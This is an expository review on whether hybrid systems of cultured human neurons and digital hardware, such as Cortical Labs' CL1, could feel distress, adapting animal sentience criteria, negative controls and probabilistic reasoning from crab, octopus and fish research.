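# Criteria for Distress in Hybrid Biological and Digital Systems, Drawn from Animal Sentience Science

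## Hybrid systems and the meaning of distress

A hybrid biological and digital system, or hybrid system, is an artificial system in which living cells or tissue and digital hardware or software exchange signals and jointly produce behaviour. The living part is usually nerve tissue, because nerve cells react to electricity and generate it, so a small metal contact can carry signals in either direction. University laboratories have built such systems since the early 2000s, and in 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs began shipping one as a product.

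Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* reports that researchers and ethicists count whether this kind of tissue could ever suffer among the field's looming questions. Hank Greely, a Stanford professor of law and biosciences, thinks many of the scenarios are a long way off and some may never arise. Biologists and philosophers have faced a similar puzzle with fish, crabs and insects, which cannot describe how they feel either. They drew up lists of indicators, which are observable features that make feeling more likely without proving it. Anyone who wants to apply those lists to a machine with living parts has to know what the machine consists of and which state the indicators are supposed to detect.

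### The main kinds

Engineers and biologists have never agreed on a name for these systems. In *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review eleven overlapping terms, including "wetware computing" and "organoid intelligence". They reserve "synthetic biological intelligence" for living neural networks that perform tasks in a closed loop with digital equipment. In *Intelligent Biohybrid Neurotechnologies*, Panuccio, Semprini and colleagues (2016) use the broader term "biohybrid" for any system of biological and artificial parts, even a brain stimulator that sends pulses but records nothing. "Hybrid system" falls between the two because it includes animals and patients with implants, but only where signals pass both ways.

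The simplest kind is a neural culture on an electrode array. Nerve cells sit in a dish, usually in a thin layer, over a grid of contacts that stimulates them and records their activity. Cortical Labs' CL1 is the best-known example. Its neurons start as skin or blood cells from adult donors, as Jacobs explains in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. Technicians turn these back into stem cells, then turn the stem cells into neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The array has 64 contacts on eight square millimetres, of which users can use 60, according to Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*.

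An organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue grown from stem cells that resembles part of an organ, here part of the nervous system. The Swiss company FinalSpark keeps organoids about half a millimetre wide, with roughly 10,000 neurons each, on electrode arrays. F-News' *Biocomputer aus Menschenhirn* (2026) describes how researchers elsewhere stimulate and record from them over the internet. Biologists can also join different kinds of organoids into an assembloid. Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University connected a brainstem organoid to others to make an assembloid the size of a small blueberry, which she regards as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain. Greely, quoted in Undark, responds to talk of "mini-brains" by saying that organoids "don't have the right architecture". They resemble parts of a brain rather than a whole one.

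*Princeton scientists integrate living neurons into a computer for energy-efficient AI* (2026) reports that a Princeton team let tens of thousands of neurons grow around a flexible mesh of microscopic wires, so the electrical contacts lie inside the network instead of underneath it.

Living animals fitted with electronics are a very different case because they have a complete nervous system and a body. Talwar, Xu and colleagues (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, put electrodes into the brain areas that receive signals from a rat's left and right whiskers, and another into a reward pathway. An operator at a laptop produced a phantom touch on one side as the cue to turn, and a rewarding pulse when the rat obeyed. Insects with electronic backpacks belong in this group, as do some human patients. Panuccio and colleagues describe the NeuroPace system, an epilepsy implant that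 reads the brain's electrical activity and adjusts its stimulation to match. Whatever a rat or a patient can feel, they could feel before the surgery, which provides a starting point for judging distress that a dish of cells does not.

Some hybrid systems are robots steered by cultured cells. In 2024, teams at Tianjin University and the Southern University of Science and Technology in China used an organoid on a chip to control a robot's tracking, grasping and obstacle avoidance, as Science Focus' *Step aside, Futurama* (2024) reported. The small humanoid in the publicity pictures, which appeared to have a brain in its head, was only a model of what future machines might look like, according to Popular Science's *Lab-grown human brain tissue used to control robot*. A robot of this kind is a culture or an organoid connected by cable to a body, and the body may contribute very little to what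 the cells undergo.

### Once round the loop

Most of these systems work as a closed loop, in which the cells' activity changes a real or simulated world and the result returns to the cells. In an open loop, the device stimulates the tissue regardless of what the tissue does. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, gives enough detail to follow one cycle of a closed loop.

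Their world is a simulated, walled grid of six squares by six, with a piece of "food" on one square. The food gives off an "odour" that fades with distance. A simulated agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. Software reduces the agent's situation to one number, *x*, which is −1 if the odour is strongest to the left, 0 if straight ahead, and +1 if to the right or behind.

An encoder then converts the number into a rate of electrical pulses:

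F = Fmin + (Fmax − Fmin) × (x + 1) / 2

One of the settings that worked best uses a range of 4 to 40 pulses per second. Odour to the left produces 4 pulses per second, odour ahead produces 22, and odour to the right or behind produces 40. Every contact in the input region delivers the same rate at the same time, so the position of the pulses doesn't indicate which way to turn.

The neurons under those contacts fire, and the activity spreads through the culture along the connections the cells formed as they matured over about 60 days. Meanwhile, the array records spikes, the brief electrical discharges of neurons, in three other regions, each assigned to one of the three actions. The decoder, the software that turns recorded cell activity into actions or answers, counts the spikes in each region and picks the region with the largest count relative to the culture's earlier spontaneous activity.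 The agent then takes the action assigned to that region.

The software then scores the result as +2 for reaching the food, −0.2 for hitting a wall, and otherwise the change in odour strength. A positive score triggers five regular bursts of pulses at 100 per second. A score of zero or below triggers random stimulation, in which each contact has a one-in-three chance of being used and the pulses come at irregular intervals. At the faster of the two best timings, the culture receives about two seconds of input and then four seconds of feedback before the next turn begins.

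"Food", "odour" and "wall" exist only in the program and in the programmers' heads. The cells receive only trains of electrical pulses that differ in rate and regularity. The labels on the feedback call for the same caution. Zhou and colleagues call their irregular pulses "plasticity inducing" because the pulses are meant to loosen the existing pattern of response. In the Dresden classification study, where a CL1 culture sorted images of handwritten zeros and ones, Schottlender and colleagues call the two signals "reward" and "punishment". The punishment is four seconds of pulses at 5 per second, and the reward is a tenth of a second at 100 per second, with the same current. The engineers named the signals for the effects they hope to have on the culture, so the names are not evidence that one signal feels pleasant and the other unpleasant.

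Systems also differ in how much the software contributes to their performance. The grid-world decoder follows a fixed counting rule. The Dresden researchers first showed the culture known images without feedback and trained a decoder on the recorded responses, so part of the final performance comes from the decoder's training.

### The CL1 in late 2026

The CL1 is a self-contained box with its own life support, which regulates gases and temperature and filters out waste. Cortical Labs advertises that the cells live for up to six months. Jacobs gives the price as about $35,000, or $20,000 per unit in racks of thirty. In December 2026 the newspaper Al Bayan, relaying a report in *Nature*, reported a price of about $38,000, some 40 customers and about 4,000 people waiting for access (*خلايا دماغية للإيجار.. هل تستأجر الشركات عقلك مستقبلاً؟*). The CL1's appeal is mostly its low energy use. Zhou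 and colleagues measured 67 units over two days and found a median draw of 22.7 watts, far below that of a workstation with a graphics processor.

The number of neurons in the box is hard to establish. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* gives 200,000 for the culture that played Doom, which TechSpot says is lower than the figures in earlier coverage. The Dresden group, which used a CL1 through the company's cloud service, reports approximately 800,000. CNews' *Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* gives 16 million for a cluster of 20 units, which is also 800,000 per unit.

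The company's own methods section is the best evidence for the neuron count. For the mixed cultures in the grid-world study, technicians placed 100,000 cortical neurons and 100,000 hippocampal-type neurons on each chip, in some cases over a layer of 70,000 supporting cells called astrocytes. They left out the hippocampal cells in the cortical-only cultures. About 200,000 neurons therefore looks right for recent mixed cultures. The larger figure probably comes from the 2022 culture that learned to play Pong, to which Jacobs attaches it, though batches may differ. Both figures count cells at planting, and not all of them were necessarily alive two months later. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a honeybee's has somewhat under a million, so the two figures span most of the range between two insects whose own sentience is disputed. Neither figure measures how the cells connect.

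The number of units is also growing. On 6 August 2026 the National University of Singapore's medical school, in partnership with the data-centre company DayOne, showed guests a rack of 20 CL1s, the prototype of what it calls a biological data centre (NUS Medicine, 2026). TechSpot reported plans for 120 units in Melbourne and as many as 1,000 in Singapore. NUS Medicine's announcement refers to "brain-like organoids", but the CL1 cultures that Zhou and colleagues describe were mostly single layers on a flat chip, and the two tissues raise different questions. In October Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system that connects 15 CL1s. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that HIVE improved performance and resilience in learning tasks. If anything in such a network could feel, it is not obvious whether to count one subject or fifteen, a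 problem that rarely arises with animals.

Infobae's *Crean un perro robot controlado por neuronas humanas vivas* (2026) reported that Cortical Labs connected a culture of living human neurons to a four-legged robot and steered it to a target on a simple map, giving the neurons feedback after each movement. Brett Kagan, a co-founder of the company, presented it as a simple demonstration that progress in biological systems can carry over to the real world. The robot cannot cope with a street or with unexpected events. Techno-Science's *A robot dog guided by living human neurons* adds that the device still relies heavily on conventional electronics, and distinguishes it from the Honda study, which took place entirely in simulation. Kagan's remarks in CNews suggest that the neurons are meant to help choose where to go, since robots already have good physical control. If so, a stumble or a flinch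 in the robot's legs would be poor evidence about the cells.

### Nociception, pain, stress and distress

People who ask whether a hybrid system could suffer tend to use four words interchangeably. The words refer to four different things, each of the first three of which can occur without the next.

Nociception is the process by which nerves detect and signal damaging or potentially damaging stimuli. It can occur without any feeling. If a doctor pinches the toe of a patient whose spinal cord is completely severed at chest level, the leg may pull back. The signal travels from the toe to the lower spinal cord and back out to the muscles without reaching the brain, and the patient reports feeling nothing.

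The International Association for the Study of Pain, in its revised 2020 definition, describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. The resemblance clause covers people who feel pain in a limb they have lost. In its notes, the association adds that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and that pain can never be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. It also says that a creature's inability to communicate does not rule out that it is in pain. Both points apply to a neural culture, which has plenty of neural activity but no way to report pain.

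Stress is the body's response to a challenge. In mammals it includes a faster heartbeat and the release of hormones such as adrenaline and cortisol. Pain often causes stress, but the brief pain of a pinprick usually leaves cortisol about the same. Stress also doesn't have to feel bad. Koolhaas and colleagues (2011), in *Stress revisited*, point out that the stress hormone corticosterone rises in male rats when they mate or win a fight, as well as when they lose one. Cell biologists also use the word for single cells, including yeast, that overheat or run short of oxygen. A technician who says that the neurons in a CL1 are stressed is most likely describing their chemistry.

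Distress is a felt negative state that matters to the welfare of whoever has it. It includes pain, but also fear, nausea, breathlessness and the panic of a young animal separated from its mother, none of which has to be painful. Laboratory-animal guidelines often use the word more narrowly, for the condition of an animal that can no longer cope with stress. The wider meaning suits hybrid systems better. Cultured tissue has no skin to injure and no adrenal glands, so a search for pain or stress hormones would almost certainly find nothing, even if the tissue could feel bad in some other way.

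### Why valence is the thing to look for

Distress and pain always feel bad to the individual experiencing them, whereas nociception and stress can occur without any bad feeling. The good or bad quality of an experience is its valence, and sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence. Valence matters to welfare because welfare is how well things go for an individual from its own point of view. A state that feels bad makes things go worse for that individual, and the bad feeling is reason enough to want the state to stop.

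Intelligence is not a measure of the capacity for distress. A person with advanced dementia who scalds a hand suffers no less for having lost the ability to do arithmetic. A chess program can beat every human alive, yet nobody worries that losing distresses it. In the grid world, Zhou and colleagues found that cultures with well-chosen settings scored 1.18 to 1.25 times as high as a standard machine-learning program given the same number of practice steps. These scores are not evidence of whether the cultures felt anything, and a culture that failed the task completely could be in distress while a high-scoring one was not. Responsiveness alone is not evidence of distress either, since the leg of the patient with the severed spinal cord also responds.

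Some philosophers think this gives feeling too much weight. On desire-based theories of welfare, the frustration of a goal is bad for whoever has the goal, even if they never feel it. David Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), argues that a conscious being with no pleasure or pain would still matter morally. If either view is right, a hybrid system could matter morally without being able to suffer, so evidence against distress would not settle whether we owe it anything. But these views expand what matters morally without changing what distress is, so testing for distress still means looking for valence.

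The word "sentience" also needs care. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the Pong culture, uses the word to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. A spam filter that adjusts itself to incoming mail arguably meets that standard. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues objected in the same journal in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023). Much of the dispute is about what the word should mean, and it doesn't settle whether the cells feel anything. Cells can adapt to their input, as the Pong experimenters say theirs did, without anything feeling good or bad to them.

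## How animal researchers infer feeling from indicators

Because nobody can observe valence directly, animal sentience researchers have checked animals against lists of indicators since the early 1990s. No single indicator is conclusive, so their findings depend heavily on how they combine several.

### Three decades of lists

The British zoologist Patrick Bateson published an early list of indicators in 1991. *Assessing Sentience in Artificial Entities* (Ladak, 2021) summarises it as eight features that together would suggest sentience. They include nociceptors (sensory nerve cells that respond to damaging stimuli), brain structures comparable to the human cerebral cortex, and pathways connecting the two. *Defining pain and painful sentience in animals* (Walters, 2018) describes the approach as triangulation. Biologists try to infer pain from several indirect signs, much as a surveyor locates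 a distant hill by taking bearings from several places.

In the same year a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics, led by Smith and Boyd, published seven criteria. Five concerned anatomy and drugs, including opioid receptors. The two behavioural criteria were that the animal reacts to harm much as a human would and that it becomes unwilling to go through the procedure again. A European food-safety panel applied these criteria in 2005, and its report shaped the EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments.

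Sneddon, Elwood and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and assessing animal pain*, expanded the list to 17 features. Four are anatomical: nociceptors, pathways from them to the central nervous system, processing in the brain, and receptors for painkilling drugs. Six are reactions to harm: physiological changes, movement away, departures from normal behaviour, protective behaviour, rubbing or limping or guarding, and responses that take priority over other stimuli. Three concern painkillers: they reduce the animal's response, the animal takes them by itself, and it will give something up to get them. The other four are altered choices after harm, learning which cue signals relief, giving something up to avoid the harm, and trading the harm off against other needs. Sneddon and colleagues thought such criteria could demonstrate pain "beyond a reasonable doubt", a stronger claim than most later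 authors would make.

Walters reproduces their tally of the features found in at least one species of each group. Mammals had all 17, birds and fish 16, decapods (crabs, lobsters and their relatives) 14, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) 12, reptiles and amphibians 9, and insects 8. The order does not show which groups are more likely to feel pain. Reptiles and amphibians probably came out below crabs because fewer people had run the experiments on them. Decapods came out above cephalopods because of two features, giving something up to avoid harm and weighing harm against other needs, which are close to being the same ability.

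### Eight criteria and their grades

The most widely used list now comes from *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, a report for the British government by Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021). They drew on more than 300 studies and revised the Smith and Boyd criteria, which they found too narrow in some places and too easy to meet in others. For example, an invertebrate might regulate its pain with chemicals other than opioids. A person's hand leaves a hot stove before the pain arrives, so a similar withdrawal in an animal is no evidence of pain. Unwillingness to repeat a procedure may also only be sensitisation, a general increase in responsiveness after a stimulus, which happens in jellyfish and sea anemones.

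Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) then published a journal version, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, which gave the criteria the short names in the table below. They explain that they used fewer behavioural criteria than Sneddon and colleagues to avoid treating very similar behaviours as independent evidence. For instance, taking a painkiller and giving something up to get one now fall under a single criterion.

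| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociception | Has receptors for damaging stimuli | Very high | High |
| 2. Sensory integration | Has brain regions that can combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Integrated nociception | Has nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low |
| 4. Analgesia | Responds differently to harm under its own nerve chemicals, or under painkillers and similar drugs, as if they eased a bad feeling | High | Very high |
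| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest central processing and a common measure of value | Medium | Low |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Tends, guards or rubs an injury in a way that probably requires representing where it is | Very high | Very high |
| 7. Associative learning | Links harm with a neutral stimulus, or learns new ways to avoid harm | Very high | High |
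| 8. Analgesia preference | When injured, learns to take a painkiller, prefers a place that offers one, or puts it before needs such as food | High | Very low |
| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | | 7 | 5 |
| Overall evidence of sentience | | Very strong | Strong |

The grades measure confidence that the animal meets the criterion, not that it is sentient. "Very high" means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. "High" means Birch and colleagues are convinced although some doubt remains, and "medium" means they have concerns about the reliability of the studies. "Low" means there is little evidence either way. The crabs' "very low" for analgesia preference therefore reflects a lack of evidence, not a finding that injured crabs refused painkillers.

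Birch and colleagues judge the overall evidence for sentience by counting the criteria that an animal meets with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight count as very strong evidence, five or six as strong, three or four as substantial, and two as some evidence. With one or none, sentience is unknown if nobody has done the research, and unlikely if good research shows that the other indicators are absent. True crabs meet five criteria, so if a reviewer lowered the confidence for one of them to "medium", the verdict would drop from strong to substantial.

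Octopuses rank above crabs in Birch and colleagues' assessment, the reverse of the 2014 order. New experiments on octopuses probably explain part of the change. But Birch and colleagues also merged the two features that had ranked decapods higher, and they graded hermit crabs separately from true crabs. The number of indicators an animal meets depends on how the list groups behaviours and animals.

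The list is also mostly about injury. Birch and colleagues define sentience as the capacity for any feelings, good or bad, but they focus on pain because the law does and because scientists have studied it most. The criteria involving nociceptors, wound care and painkillers apply only to a body that can be injured, so cultured tissue could fail to meet most of the list whatever it felt. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) accepts that some animals may be sentient without feeling pain, and he would also count sophisticated learning, attention, working memory and planning as evidence of sentience.

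### How indicators add up

Birch and colleagues chose not to weight the criteria numerically because any particular numbers would be somewhat arbitrary. A calculation with invented numbers is still useful because it shows an assumption that is easy to miss when simply counting criteria.

Suppose that before any tests an animal has a 10% chance of being sentient, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a certain indicator is three times likelier in a sentient animal than in a non-sentient one. The rule for updating is:

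new odds = old odds × (probability of the indicator if sentient ÷ probability of the indicator if not sentient)

One such indicator raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A second raises them to 9:9, or 50%, and a third to 27:9, or 75%.

This multiplication is only valid if the indicators are independent, meaning that once we know whether the animal is sentient, finding one indicator doesn't make the others more likely. If a single mechanism produces all three, so that any animal with one has the others whether or not it is sentient, then the second and third indicators add no evidence and the probability stays at 25%. Most real cases will fall in between. If overlap reduces the second and third ratios from 3 to 1.5 each, the probability is about 43%.

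The eight criteria overlap. The third, pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions, requires the first two, which are the nociceptors and the regions themselves. An animal that met only these three would reach the grade of "substantial" on anatomy alone. In her foreword to the 2021 report, the psychologist Nicola Clayton asks whether the two criteria about painkillers are also linked. In *Animal sentience research*, their reply to about 30 commentaries, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) concede that the criteria are not fully independent but prefer a long and varied list to relying on one or two items. That seems reasonable for animals, because separate laboratories study separate abilities. Overlap could be a bigger problem in a hybrid system, where one piece of software might produce several indicators at once.

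The same arithmetic shows how much a failed test should lower the probability of sentience. If 90% of sentient animals and 30% of non-sentient ones have an ability, finding it triples the odds of sentience. If researchers look properly and it isn't there, the odds fall to a seventh of what they were, and the probability drops from 10% to under 2%. If a more demanding ability is found in only 30% of sentient animals and 10% of the others, finding it also triples the odds, but failing to find it only lowers the probability to 8%. If nobody has looked, the probability should stay at 10%. In their reviews of cephalopods, decapods and insects, Crump and colleagues never found a case where the evidence suggested that the animals failed a criterion, so their scheme has had little use so far in weighing evidence against sentience. They suggest that journals may be reluctant to publish negative results,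 though they would expect the same pattern if the animals are sentient.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the reasoning behind most of the behavioural indicators goes roughly like this:

1. In humans, bad feelings accompany certain abilities, such as flexibly weighing an injury against a reward, and people do not seem to exercise these abilities without feeling anything.
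2. The animal has one of these abilities, and good experiments exclude a reflex or some other simple explanation.
3. The ability probably has the same kind of cause in the animal as in humans, because the two share ancestors and natural selection shaped both.
4. Nobody gave the animal the ability by design or trained it to imitate a creature that feels.
5. So the ability raises the probability that the animal feels.

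The biologist Marian Dawkins disputes the opening premise. Many complex processes run unconsciously in people, and she suggests that animals could resemble us in our "unconscious mode". Crump and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence that people can unconsciously weigh a risk of injury against a reward, direct care flexibly to a wound, or seek out painkillers in sophisticated ways. They admit that the evidence on learning keeps changing. A 2007 study suggested that people can learn from rewards signalled by images they never consciously see, but a 2021 study suggested that they cannot.

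Researchers usually leave the premise about ancestry unstated because every animal satisfies it, but much of their argument depends on it. Other mammals have a neocortex with the same six layers as ours, and almost all scientists agree that they are sentient. Birds have a structure that is organized differently but has similar connections. Fish have nothing that closely resembles a neocortex, and a few scientists still doubt that they feel pain. Invertebrates and humans have evolved separately for more than 500 million years.

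Shared ancestry offers only limited support for the idea that octopuses feel. They inherited nerve cells and much of their chemistry from ancestors they share with us, but not the layout of their brains. The rest of the support comes from natural selection, which can reach the same result by different routes. Octopuses can see, for example, though their eyes are built very differently from ours. If feeling helps an animal compare its needs and act on the most urgent one, evolution might have produced it more than once.

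The philosopher Patrick Butlin and others reply that the link between these abilities and feeling has only been observed in humans, and that other animals might have evolved unconscious ways of doing the same things. Crump and colleagues accept this for any single ability, but think it becomes less plausible as the abilities accumulate, since an unconscious substitute would have had to evolve for each one. Their argument is weaker if one unconscious mechanism could supply several of the abilities, because those indicators would then not be independent evidence of feeling.

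A machine made only of electronics has no ancestors in common with us, and its abilities come from engineers or from training. Ladak gives the example of a robot that plays a recording of "I'm in pain!" whenever someone drops it. The recording is no evidence of pain, although the same words from a human would be about the best evidence available. Birch calls the broader difficulty the gaming problem. A designer or learning system that has picked up which behaviours people treat as signs of sentience can produce them for that reason, and Birch would discount any marker that may have arisen this way. Crump and colleagues welcome attempts to apply their criteria to AI, but warn that the reasons for choosing those criteria may not hold outside evolved biological systems.

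Hybrid systems only partly break these premises. The neurons in a CL1 share our ancestry and chemistry because they grew from a human donor's cells, but natural selection did not shape their arrangement in a flat layer on a chip. Engineers also chose how to translate the culture's activity into actions, so when the simulated agent in the grid world turns away from a wall, both the cells and the decoder contribute to the turn. For a rat with electrodes in its brain, all the premises hold for whatever the rat does by itself and become doubtful only for movements that the equipment produces.

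### Checking indicators for false alarms

Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, propose a test for indicators of feeling. They argue that before researchers use a behaviour as evidence of feeling, they should look for it in subjects that presumably feel nothing. If it occurs there, a sceptic can always explain it without appealing to feeling. Mason and Lavery use four groups of such subjects as negative controls: plants and single-celled organisms; spinal cords disconnected from the brain; mammals and birds whose cerebrum has been surgically removed ("decerebrate" animals); and people who are unaware of a stimulus because they are asleep, anaesthetised or unable to detect it consciously.

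These subjects can do a surprising amount. The leaves of the sensitive mimosa close when someone touches them or holds a lit match near them, and the local anaesthetic lidocaine weakens the reaction to the match. Decerebrate rats cry out at a harmful stimulus, turn to the injured spot and lick or bite it, and morphine weakens their reflexes. Sleeping people can learn that a signal predicts a shock, and even a spinal cord cut off from the brain can learn to hold a leg in a position that avoids shocks.

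That is a problem for several of the eight criteria. Drugs can reduce the response to harm in a mimosa as well as in a crab, so this effect doesn't distinguish the two unless the drug acts in some more specific way. Decerebrate rats lick their wounds, as intact rats do. Even seeking out a drug, which Birch and colleagues consider especially compelling evidence, may not always require the drug to have a conscious effect. Mason and Lavery cite a study in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing. However, those people were following instructions and were not injured, so their situation differs from that of an animal that discovers for itself what relieves a wound.

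Negative controls can also help refine an indicator. A decerebrate rat stops attending to its injury and goes back to grooming as soon as the stimulus ends, whereas an intact rat keeps licking the injury and avoids the experimenter afterwards. Wound care that outlasts the stimulus is therefore better evidence than wound care in general. Mason and Lavery see most promise in abilities that their controls seem to lack, such as learning an arbitrary new action for a reward, or using information after a delay. People with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field because their visual cortex is damaged, can still reach around an obstacle there, but not if they have to wait two seconds before reaching.

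The weakness of these controls is that nobody can be certain they feel nothing. Mason and Lavery assume that mammals and birds need a cerebrum to experience anything, and they acknowledge that some researchers disagree. If a decerebrate rat does feel something, using it as a control would lead scientists to reject a good indicator. It is much safer to assume that a mimosa feels nothing, so the case against an indicator is strongest when every kind of control shows it. An indicator that sometimes appears without feeling can still be useful. In the calculation above, it becomes worthless only when it is as common without feeling as with it.

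Birch and colleagues did a less demanding check of their criteria, noting that laboratory rats would meet all eight, while jellyfish and sea anemones would convincingly meet none. This is somewhat reassuring, but a sea anemone is an easy case. A decerebrate rat is a much harder one because it has most of an animal's anatomy but supposedly none of the feeling.

### Experience or information processing

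A more basic objection concerns the human experiments that these inferences rely on. In May 2026, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux published *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* in the journal *Neuron*. Lau's own institute, the Institute for Basic Science, summarizes their argument in *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* Psychologists usually study unconscious perception by making a stimulus hard to perceive. In visual masking, for example, they flash a picture briefly and follow it at once with another pattern, so that the viewer reports seeing nothing. Lau and his co-authors object that masking often weakens the brain's processing of the picture as well as removing the experience of it. When people then fail at a task, the cause may be the weaker processing rather than the missing experience.

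If they are right, the human premise in the argument above has less support. Crump and colleagues link learning from the consequences of one's actions to sentience partly because people seem unable to do it with stimuli they cannot consciously perceive. But a stimulus too faint to see may also be too faint to learn from. An indicator based on such a study might reflect good information processing, which a neural culture or an ordinary computer program could have without feeling anything.

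Lau and his co-authors argue that we cannot yet tell from the usual methods whether animals, organoids or AI systems have experience. This would pull every ratio in the earlier calculation towards 1. If three independent indicators each multiply the odds of sentience by 1.5 instead of 3, they raise a 10% starting probability to about 27%, not 75%.

They recommend more work on conditions such as blindsight, where experience disappears while much of the processing survives. The finding that people with blindsight fail after a two-second delay is evidence of this kind, and it gives some support to working memory as an indicator. But it concerns sight, and Mason and Lavery stress that we can infer little about whether anything feels bad to an animal from evidence that it consciously sees. Another proposal is to look for the same split within animals. The review *Animal sentience* recommends borrowing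 methods from human research to separate conscious from unconscious perception in other species, and Butlin suggests checking whether an ability disappears when the animal is presumably unaware of the stimulus. Crump and colleagues agree that this would be compelling. But if experimenters used masking to do this, they would face the problem that Lau and his co-authors describe.

### Revising the list as results come in

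Defenders of indicators mostly accept that today's lists contain mistakes and propose to correct them as research proceeds. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how, comparing the task to the invention of the thermometer. At first, people had only their sense of hot and cold to judge thermometers by. Once several thermometers agreed with one another, people could use them to correct that sense.

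For consciousness, the procedure would start with healthy adults who can report what they experience. Scientists would keep the tests that agree with the reports and with each other, then try them on a neighbouring group, such as infants or unresponsive patients. If four tests agreed in adults but one disagreed with the rest in infants, scientists would trust that test less in infants, and perhaps in adults too, and take the revised set to the next group. Bayne and colleagues place organoids and AI systems among the groups furthest from healthy adults, so by this procedure a dish of neurons should be tested late. They also warn that a test's error rate can change from one group to another. For example, following a spoken command is excellent evidence of consciousness in a brain-injured patient but poor evidence in a chatbot.

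Birch has developed a similar idea for animals. As Mason and Lavery describe it, he assumes only that conscious experience assists some cognitive abilities, without committing to a theory of what experience is. If that is right, those abilities should tend to occur together, and a cluster of them is better evidence of experience than any one alone.

Agreement between tests strengthens the evidence, because errors of different kinds should not coincide very often. But it doesn't fully answer Lau and his co-authors, since the tests could all be detecting sophisticated information processing rather than experience. To rule that out, scientists would need cases where one occurs without the other, so blindsight and the negative controls matter to this strategy too.

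Several commentators objected to the associative-learning criterion because simple conditioning, in which a signal overlaps in time with a shock, probably happens unconsciously in people. In reply, Crump and colleagues proposed a version that excludes simple conditioning and gives extra weight to learning from consequences, learning across a gap in time, and reversal learning, where the meanings of two signals swap. Yet Mason and Lavery had already cited decerebrate guinea pigs that learned across a gap and decerebrate cats that learned a reversal. Either the amended criterion needs tightening again, or those animals are more capable of experience than most scientists assume.

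Clusters of indicators may also be harder to find in built systems. In animals, advanced abilities tend to rest on more basic ones, so an animal that can do one difficult thing can usually do many simpler things. Ladak points out that engineers can give a machine one ability at a very high level and leave out the rest. If a hybrid system shows one striking indicator and no related ones, often the most likely explanation is that someone built it that way.

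## Detecting damage and sending the signal to a centre

Three of the eight criteria for animals concern anatomy: nociceptors, integrating brain regions, and pathways between them. These seem the easiest criteria to check in a hybrid system, because a biologist can search for the parts before the system does anything. They are also the easiest to meet on purpose, since laboratories can now grow versions of most of the parts.

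### From the fingertip to the brain

When someone touches a hot pan, the heat opens channel proteins in the endings of nociceptors in the skin. One of these proteins, TRPV1, also responds to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, so researchers often use capsaicin in place of heat. The nociceptor's cell body sits in a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells beside the spinal cord, and its signals enter the cord at the dorsal horn. There, a network of short connecting neurons strengthens or weakens the signal before it goes to the brain (van Strien and Hollmann, *Pain Perception and Modulation*, 2025). Inflammation or nerve injury can upset this balance. A painful stimulus may then hurt more than usual (hyperalgesia), or a harmless one may start to hurt (allodynia).

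A withdrawal reflex can be complete at this stage. The connecting neurons also excite motor neurons in the same part of the cord, which make muscles pull the hand away without the brain's help. Biologists can grow much of this reflex arc in a dish. *Human sensorimotor organoids derived from healthy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis stem cells* reports organoids that formed junctions with muscle, and about 30% of the sorted and stained neurons were sensory and 54% were motor. If a muscle in such a dish twitched when someone added capsaicin, that would be good evidence of nociception and a reflex, but very little evidence of anything else.

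The signals that continue to the brain are already sorted by type. Xiang, Khajeh and colleagues (2026), in *A synaptic wiring diagram underlying modality-specific ascending pathways*, traced the connections in a mouse's dorsal horn with an electron microscope. Nociceptors connect directly to one population of neurons that project to the brain, and cold sensors to another. The brain can therefore distinguish damage from cold by which neurons are firing, even though they all use the same kind of electrical spike.

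The signals for reflexes and aversion may separate as early as the spinal cord. *Parallel Spinal Pathways for Transmitting Reflexive and Affective Dimensions of Nocifensive Behaviors* describes experiments on mice bred so that light could activate one class of nociceptor at a time. Activating one class produced reflexes, while activating the class that carries TRPV1 produced aversion and behaviour suggesting a negative emotional state. The researchers think the signals take separate routes through the deep and superficial layers of the dorsal horn. After a nerve injury, activating the first class could also produce aversion, so the separation is not fixed.

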